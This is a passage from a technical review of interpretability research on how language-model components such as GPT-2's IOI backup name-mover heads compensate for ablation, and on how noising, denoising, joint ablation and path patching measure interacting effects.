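The heart also compensates for disturbances, but this can take anywhere from seconds to years, and the muscle itself can change in the process. A network compensates within a single forward pass, while its weights stay fixed.

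### Why does self-repair occur?

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect, but they have not tested this.

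Rushing and Nanda favour a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a running prediction of the next token. Several heads may be able to do the same job. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and writes a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

The backup name movers fit this account. On general text they sometimes move names without any ablation. In the IOI task, they also start moving names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, so the hypothesis can't describe every component. They also warn that some self-repair may be only a side effect of putting the network into states that no input would produce, as the normalization effect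 seems to be.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for the components that cover for a given set. They tested their method on the name movers in GPT-2 small, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and ablations reduced it as follows:

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed singly | Loss when removed together |
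|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone lowers performance only a little, because the other remains, but removing both lowers it by about 1.9 times the sum of the two separate drops. Someone who ablated one head at a time would therefore underestimate how much the task depends on these eleven heads.

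The method measures how much more each remaining head matters once the name movers are gone. Let $z_0$ be the intact network's logits and $z_M$ the logits after removing a set of heads $M$. For a head $u$ and a removed set $S$, the two effects are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

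The size of a change $v$ in the logits is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. The formula gives more weight to tokens that the model considers likely. It ignores any amount added equally to every logit, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

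Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact network can miss a backup completely. In their example, $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1 - q)\,b\,]\,w.$$

Here $b$ is the backup's activity, normally 1, and $w$ is the signal that produces the right answer. Another component has the same activity but is not in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

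While $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect, just as with the irrelevant component. Once $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $b$, so the whole signal depends on the backup. No score that uses only a component's own activity, its gradient and its single ablation in the intact network could distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

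To test the score on real heads, the researchers used it to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers, eight of which were known backups. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The score's ROC-AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. Measuring effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting the original effects, gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing effects before and after the removal. The ranking was less precise at the top, where four of the first eight heads were backups.

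To test whether any large disturbance would have exposed the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40. Normalization does not explain the result either, because the score for removing the name movers rose to 0.983 when the divisors were kept at their values from the intact model.

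Wang and colleagues had also found the eight backups by removing the name movers, so the backups were not an entirely independent check on the score. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to compile another list of five heads, which attend to the indirect object and copy names but contribute little directly. The score identified these heads just as well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.983.

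The backups also account for some of the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead held the eight heads with the highest scores at their intact outputs, it fell by a further 0.90.

In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers identified the real backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of each component by itself. The match was poorer when the researchers removed the heads chosen this way along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups instead.

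Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with directly measured repair in 12 further tests, covering four groups of heads and three forms of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. They also tried the method on induction heads in eight other models. In all eight, removing the ten heads it chose, along with the main induction heads, did more damage than removing ten random heads, and in five it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads.

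### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is usually present before any ablation. A single ablation shows how a later component behaves at only one altered value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. To tell them apart, they varied the size of the change in steps.

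They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

If a core neuron has activity $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, the researchers set it to

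$$m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its own value, at $-1$ it takes its partner's value, and at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false. Any ablation that sets the neuron to a value $v$ therefore corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

Suppose the neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of $-1.5$, which pushes the neuron beyond its value for "false". On the false statement the dose is $+1.5$, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. If the two activities were 3.2 and 2.8, the doses would be $-15$ and $+15$. Mean ablation has the same problem when the two activities are close, and for some pairs in the experiment its dose was as large as 5.1.

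At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the right answer. They replaced its activity with the value it had on the partner statement, where they had also changed the core, and recorded how far the margin fell. They call this contribution $E$ and describe it with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and $\gamma$ measures how its contribution depends on that signal. One neuron in the Mistral model had an "own" value of about $-0.39$ and a $\gamma$ of about $-0.40$. By this line, it lowered the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at the midpoint, and had almost no effect once the core's signal was reversed. In an ablation study, this change would count as repair, although the neuron had only stopped lowering the margin.

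Components with a negative $\gamma$ are "counterweights", and those with a positive $\gamma$ are "relays", which pass the core's signal on. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights raise or lower words related to truth and falsity, and 81 of these came after the core. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. But they counted a component as following the law whenever its $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero. The count therefore shows how many components respond to the core, but is weak evidence of how many respond linearly.

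In a separate test of the response's shape, the researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then measured the response at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Straight segments joining the neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the lines' squared error at the new doses, and a simple curve had about a sixth. The response is therefore gradual and roughly straight, but the experiment doesn't establish that a line is the correct form.

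The response flattens beyond a dose of $-1$ and the law fails, so it doesn't apply to many ordinary ablations, including both doses in the zero-ablation example. The evidence also covers only one kind of task in these four models, apart from a small test on IOI.

Two further results support the idea that the response is built into the network. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have a larger $\gamma$, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment predicted the components' effect in the intact model about equally well, and it did not distinguish counterweights from relays. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but swapping one natural value for another may not shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

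For the IOI test, Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers as the core and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of them, a negative name mover, had a $\gamma$ of $-0.89$, more than twice the other six combined in magnitude, so in this test one head's reduced suppression was a larger response than anything the backups did.

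### Standing or recruited?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the ablation only releases a standing opposition. The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound, because "dormant" refers to the size of a head's contribution and "standing" to its slope. Suppose a head has an "own" value of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of $-0.5$. It contributes nothing at a dose of 1, so it looks irrelevant in the intact network. Its contribution rises to 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at a dose of $-1$, which follows the law exactly.

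The example in Gong and colleagues' proof behaves this way if $q$ can take values between 0 and 1. The backup's contribution is then $1 - q$, which grows steadily as the main heads weaken. It is still disputed whether real backups respond to the first small loss of signal or only after the loss passes some threshold.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements favour a steady response. They scaled down the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured how much ablating a backup then cost. The average cost rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, which is close to a straight line. The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference also suggest that suppression relaxes:

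| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

As a group, the backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation. About half of the compensation came from the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers and whose net contribution had been against the right answer.

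Two of the eight backups can't have responded to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as the two earliest name movers and their input is the same with or without it. If they matter more afterwards, it is because normalization or later components have changed the effect of their output.

Head 10.6 (head 6 in layer 10, counting from zero) is a better candidate for recruitment. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it. Of the name movers, only the two in layer 9 can affect this head, and both experiments altered those two, so the conflict must come from how the researchers altered them or how they measured the result.

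One possible reason is that zero ablation removes everything the name movers write, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' swap replaces one name with the other. A head that responds to a missing name but not to a wrong one would react only to the ablation. The measurements also differed, because Gong and colleagues recorded the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues included its effects through later components. The lack of response is also uncertain, because all ten heads responded when Ahmad and colleagues analysed the same test with a different reference.

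Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that has almost no link to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would refute their account wherever it was found. Neither experiment was well suited to finding one. Ahmad and colleagues' smallest change took the dose from 1 to $\tfrac12$, which could have missed an early threshold. Gong and colleagues began with a 25% reduction but averaged over eight heads, so sharp thresholds at different points could have averaged out to a smooth rise.

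A decisive test would track each head separately through many small reductions near the intact state, using both the swap and the scaling. It would also hold the negative name movers at their normal output, so that their weakening could not be mistaken for a response in the backups. If head 10.6 stayed flat at first and then rose sharply, that would suggest recruitment, while a steady rise from the first small reduction would support a standing response.

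## What if one component's effect depends on another?

If a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, it has no single effect to measure. Noising and denoising measure the component against different backgrounds, so their results can differ greatly. In GPT-2 small, the difference is large enough to make the most effective name mover look minor. The effects of ablating components one at a time also no longer add up to the effect of ablating those components together.

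### Four runs and two effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define these effects with four runs of the network. The prompt can be clean or corrupted, and so can the component's output:

| Prompt | Component's output | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Ordinary clean run | $Y_{11}$ |
| Clean | Corrupted | Noising | $Y_{10}$ |
| Corrupted | Clean | Denoising | $Y_{01}$ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Ordinary corrupted run | $Y_{00}$ |

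Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}.$$

The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. A positive INT means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and a negative INT means it has a smaller one. The same four-term sum gave −2 mL for contractility and preload in the heart model.

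The terms come from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to trace how a treatment works. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. In the paper's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is its indirect effect. In a network, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin.

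Authors use these names differently. The natural indirect effect that Judea Pearl introduced in 2001, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, treats "natural" and "pure" as synonyms. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls one quantity the "pure natural indirect effect" and the other the "total natural indirect effect". Anyone comparing papers has to check which prompt stayed fixed in each.

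The word "pure" can also mislead. Denoising keeps everything that bypasses the component at its corrupted value, so the clean prompt can affect the output only through the component. But the effect is still measured against the background set by the corrupted prompt, and a researcher who chooses a different corrupted prompt may get a different PIE.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component. A patched head adds its output to a stream that otherwise still reflects the original prompt. Later layers are non-linear, so their response to the head's output can depend on what else is in the stream.

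### When do noising and denoising agree?

Suppose a head and its bypass each add 1 to the stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The interaction then depends on what the later layers do with the total:

| Output of the later layers | Clean run | Noising | Denoising | Corrupted run | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The square of the total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
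| The total, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row the two contributions add, so there is no interaction. INT is also zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general formula:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in its bypass. $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation over the region between the four runs. In the squared example, the curvature is 2 and both changes are 1, so INT is 2. If both changes were twice as large, INT would be 8. Prompts that are further apart allow more interaction, but they don't always produce it, because the later computation may be nearly linear between them.

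To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means both rankings put the heads in the same order.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
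| IOI | All names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

These correlations cover all heads, including the many with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters. They may therefore exaggerate the disagreement about important heads, although some of those also move far in the ranking.

Vig and colleagues found little interaction in their study of gender bias. The effect through the components they studied and the effect through everything else added up to roughly the total effect, which they called surprising for a non-linear model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts differing by only one pronoun. But in their own test on gender-bias prompts, the rank correlation was only 0.603, so similar prompts don't guarantee agreement.

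Some networks that researchers use to test their methods have almost no interaction. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformers to give researchers test cases with known answers. Of 129 such transformers, 99 had practically no interaction for any component the researchers patched. A method that does well on these transformers may still fail on trained networks.

### What each score misses in the IOI circuit

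For their main case study, Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a corrupted version that had three unrelated names. Five heads show how far the two scores can differ:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
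| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring head 9.9's clean output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head's output does. Replacing its output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.294, about a ninth as much, and the head ranks twelfth by this measure.

Head 9.6 drops even further, though it is one of the three main name movers. Ablating it in the clean run improves the model's answer, so it ranks 142nd out of 144 by NIE, among the heads that seem to do harm. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

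Ranking by PIE misses most of the heads that the name movers depend on. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, makes the top 26 by PIE, in 19th place. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that these heads help detect a repeated name, and the corrupted sentence has no repeated name. It doesn't contain "Mary" either, so even if a restored head signals that "John" is a repeat, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

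The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects which heads seem to matter. When the researchers only swapped the two names, the interaction nearly disappeared, and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE as well. The effects also varied widely between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across sentences was larger than the average.

### Ablating the circuit costs more than ablating every head

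A second kind of interaction appears when researchers ablate several components at once. For two components or groups, $A$ and $B$, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-component interaction as

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B).$$

The interaction term measures how much the effect of ablating $A$ changes once $B$ is gone. A larger set of components has one such term for every pair, triple and larger subset. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million of them, so the scores of single heads are a poor basis for predicting the effect of ablating a group.

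For IOI, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 heads also caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 individual sentence pairs.

Earlier words can influence the final position only through heads. Replacing every head's output therefore gives the same answer as the corrupted run, and the resulting drop of 3.68 is the whole gap between the two prompts. Ablating the circuit alone causes a drop about 1.07 larger than that gap, because the remaining heads now push the model towards the wrong name. When the circuit is intact, the same heads help, and ablating them causes a drop of 1.44. The cross-component interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads is −2.52.

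Researchers often judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A loss of 1.44 may suggest that the outside heads make a modest positive contribution, but they do so only while the circuit is working.

Interactions between components can also make two components look less important than they are. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The measure is the average logit of the correct endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating only MLP layer 1 lowers this by 0.374, and ablating only MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum by 0.216, so the interaction is +0.216. The two layers' functions overlap, so ablating either one has a larger effect when the other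 is already ablated.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first described this circuit, thought most of its early MLP layers formed a chain, with each relying on the ones before it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues expected a pure chain to have only negative interactions, because ablating an earlier layer removes part of what later ones need. Layer 0 did interact negatively with layers 1, 2 and 3. But layers 2 and 3 interacted positively (+0.134), so a chain doesn't fully describe how they relate.

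### The two signs run in opposite directions

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple ways in which components $A$ and $B$ can jointly control an output. In an AND gate the output needs both, and in an OR gate either is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third, the ADDER gate, in which the two contributions add up. If $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the scores are:

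| Gate | PIE of $A$ | NIE of $A$ | INT of $A$ | Cost of ablating both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

INT and xINT have opposite signs because they make opposite comparisons. A positive INT means that $A$ has a larger effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state, while a positive xINT means that its effect is larger once $B$ has been ablated. Two components that can replace each other have a negative INT and a positive xINT, and two that depend on each other have the reverse. The table also shows why denoising a single component misses AND gates and noising one misses OR gates.

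Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different necessary functions. The IOI circuit has many AND relationships. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative xINT, because the S-inhibition heads depend on position information from the earlier heads.

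The sign of xINT is harder to interpret when a component does harm. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, as two interchangeable heads would. But ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the NIE of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. The NIE rises because head 10.7 does about half as much harm, not because it takes over the work of head 8.6.

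### Which backups respond to the name movers?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured the effect of ablating each of the eight backups, before and after ablating the three name movers:

| Backup head | NIE in the intact model | NIE without the name movers | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
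| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

Heads 10.10, 9.0 and 10.1 each have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, even though they behave like name movers and so look like natural substitutes for them. The negative INT of all three heads must therefore come mainly from interactions with other parts of the network. You can't tell from a negative INT which component a head interacts with.

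Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four fifths of the total change across the eight heads. Head 11.2 harms performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are ablated, so it is hardly an idle backup. Head 10.6, whose response to the name movers is in dispute, matters somewhat more after the ablation.

Most backups respond only slightly, which is compatible with the strong group interaction that Gong and colleagues found if a few backups produce most of it. In the same experiment, the effects of a random set of the same number of heads were roughly additive. The methods also differed, since Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and Vaidvanathan and colleagues substituted outputs from another sentence.

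### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers discussed the same problem long before anyone ablated a neural network, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to interpretability. Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When an effect has several causes that would each have been enough, it still happens without any one of them, so none of them counts as a cause under this definition.

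In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and both rocks hit it. If either hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so the counterfactual test implies that neither broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each be enough to drive a third close to its maximum. Ablating only one would change little, so a researcher testing them one at a time could dismiss both.

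In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption because the main component prevents the backup from making a difference.

Measuring the output after ablation can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In either case the bottle breaks if at least one person throws and survives otherwise, so PIE, NIE and xINT have the same values for both. A researcher has to examine the second component itself to tell them apart. In overdetermination, that component is already fully active in the intact network, whereas in preemption it becomes active only when the first is removed.

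Mueller says that in preemption, ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses the second. In the bottle example, it would miss the first cause too, because the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. Ablation can find the first cause in a network because self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing that component still changes the output.

Researchers don't know how often this makes them miss something. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects often add up, so each can be detected by itself. For example, the two MLP layers in the Greater-Than task partly overlap, but ablating either one still has a clear effect.

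Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, researchers will consistently overlook the same kinds. Effects in networks are a matter of degree, but this doesn't solve the problem, because researchers usually set a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it.

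Mueller recommends ablating components when they are active and also activating them when they are normally inactive. Activating either of two interchangeable neurons would then show its effect by producing the behaviour without the other. Varied data also helps, because a neuron that responds to geography and one that responds to politics may have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries but different effects on a broader set.

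### One pattern, opposite names

Researchers disagree about what it means when ablating two components together does less damage than the total from ablating each separately. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compared joint and separate ablations of attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the result is a single measurement that nobody has repeated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues would give the same pattern a negative xINT, which in the IOI circuit indicated that one head depended on another.

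"Redundancy" makes sense here if it means that the two ablations destroy some of the same signal, but not that one component can replace the other, because then ablating both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Ablating two first-layer heads one at a time lowers the logit difference by a total of 2.244, but ablating both together lowers it by only 0.732. The paper describes the heads as strongly redundant. However, at least one of them must have lowered the logit difference by 1.122 or more by itself, so removing both did less harm than removing that one alone. Spare copies wouldn't behave this way. More likely, the two outputs balance each other, and removing only one upsets the balance.

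*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) makes a stronger claim that has a similar problem. It concludes that a model trained on data from individual cells has no gates that need several features at once, but its results can't rule out such gates. The study ablated features three at a time. In 94.1% of 5,000 cases, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and it was larger in only seven. An AND gate of three features would also produce a smaller joint effect. Ablating any one of the features would remove the gate's output, so the effect of ablating all three would be a third of the sum of the separate effects.

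### What a single number leaves out

Even with an agreed sign, one number per pair can fail to show what the components do. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove this for a small example. Three inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the inputs gives no information about the output. If a predictor fills in unknown inputs at random, its average squared error stays at $\tfrac12$ until it has all three, then drops to zero.

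The three inputs have a joint effect, but no pair has any effect without the third. Some standard interaction scores are therefore zero for every pair and miss this joint effect. Others divide it among the pairs as values of $\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$, which makes the pairs appear to interact.

Aghilar and colleagues say that this is an exact failure in one example, not a proof about all systems. The failure is mainly a limitation of pairwise scores. The decomposition by Vaidvanathan and colleagues has a separate term for every triple of components, so measuring those terms could reveal a three-way effect.

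A more common difficulty in real networks is that two components can cooperate in one context and replace each other in another. A single number could then be close to zero because the two relationships cancel. Aghilar and colleagues propose to describe each component by three numbers instead. They measure how much it helps in every combination of the other components and define

- uniqueness as its smallest contribution in any combination;
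- redundancy as its ordinary single-component score minus the smallest contribution;
- synergy as its largest contribution minus that ordinary score.

Aghilar and colleagues tested ten heads of the IOI circuit in all 1,024 on/off combinations. Name mover 10.0 seemed slightly harmful by the ordinary ablation score (−0.235), but its contribution ranged from −0.245 to 0.783, depending on which other heads were working. The contribution of name mover 9.6 ranged from −1.214 to 0.192. They link this negative value to backup behaviour, although 9.6 is a main name mover and their ten heads include no backups.

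For pairs, the strongest cooperation (synergy) and the strongest redundancy are reported separately. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so a single score would have hidden much of both. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe these pairs as a serial dependency, and the formula in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* would classify them as redundant rather than synergistic.

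Getting the same detail for all 26 heads in the circuit would require testing about 67 million combinations. The scores also use the largest and smallest values, so one unusual combination can determine the result even if it reveals little about how the network normally behaves.

### Is interaction an error or a finding?

A researcher who wants to describe each component separately has good reason to treat interaction as an error. If a head's score changes with the state of other heads, the score isn't a property of that head. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, report that medical statisticians often regard interaction as a nuisance because it makes direct and indirect effects harder to separate.

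They argue that it can instead reveal how a disease works. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is an interaction between reflux and inflammation. High doses of radiation permanently damage the ovaries or testicles, which causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so this is a pure indirect effect. A doctor who knew which kind of effect was involved would know whether removing the original cause could still help.

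Discarding the interaction can also remove the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

The induction heads in the IOI circuit are a similar case to the protein. Their PIE is close to zero, and subtracting INT from their NIE would remove nearly all the evidence that the model depends on them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interaction as its own result.

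This is the better policy for most purposes, because the PIE and the NIE are each correct for the run they are measured on. To find out what happens when a head is deleted from a working model, the NIE is the right measure, including the interaction.

Interpreting the interaction is harder than measuring it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in the IOI circuit because they already knew what its heads do. They caution that where functions are spread across many components, INT will mix several relationships. Even in this circuit, the induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, although the first help the model and the second harm it.

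## Does fixing more components or testing sets give better attributions?

Each approach corrects some misleading attributions, but neither gives a component a single true score. Holding more of the network fixed stops other components from compensating for an ablation, but the result then describes a network that can't respond as it normally would. Ablating components in sets can reveal backup components that single ablations miss, but there are far too many sets to test them all.

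### Following one route through the network

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit, measures one component's effect along a chosen route. To find how head A affects the output through a later head B, a researcher first runs the clean and corrupted prompts and saves every head's output. She then reruns the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, holding all the other heads at their clean outputs, and records B's input. The MLP layers between A and B recompute, so the route includes them. Finally, she reruns the clean prompt, gives B the recorded input and lets everything after B recompute.

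This separates a head's own effect from compensation by other heads. For example, suppose a main head adds $a$ to the logit difference, where $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later backup head adds $0.8(1 - a)$.

| Where the main head's corrupted output goes | Main head adds | Backup adds | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everywhere (ordinary noising) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
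| Only directly to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only to the backup | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

The effects along the two routes, 1 and −0.8, add up to the ordinary effect of 0.2 only because this example is linear. In a real network, the routes can interact. Path patching also puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce, because the output receives one version of the main head's signal and the backup receives another.

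### Freezing attention patterns

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic froze much more of the network to map all the steps that lead to one output. They call such a map an attribution graph, and its units are features rather than neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers while keeping most features inactive on any one input.

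The transcoder copies the MLP layers imperfectly. When it replaced them in a small research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only about half of the tests. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that the outputs match exactly. They also freeze each head's attention weights and the divisors used in layer normalization at their values from the ordinary run.

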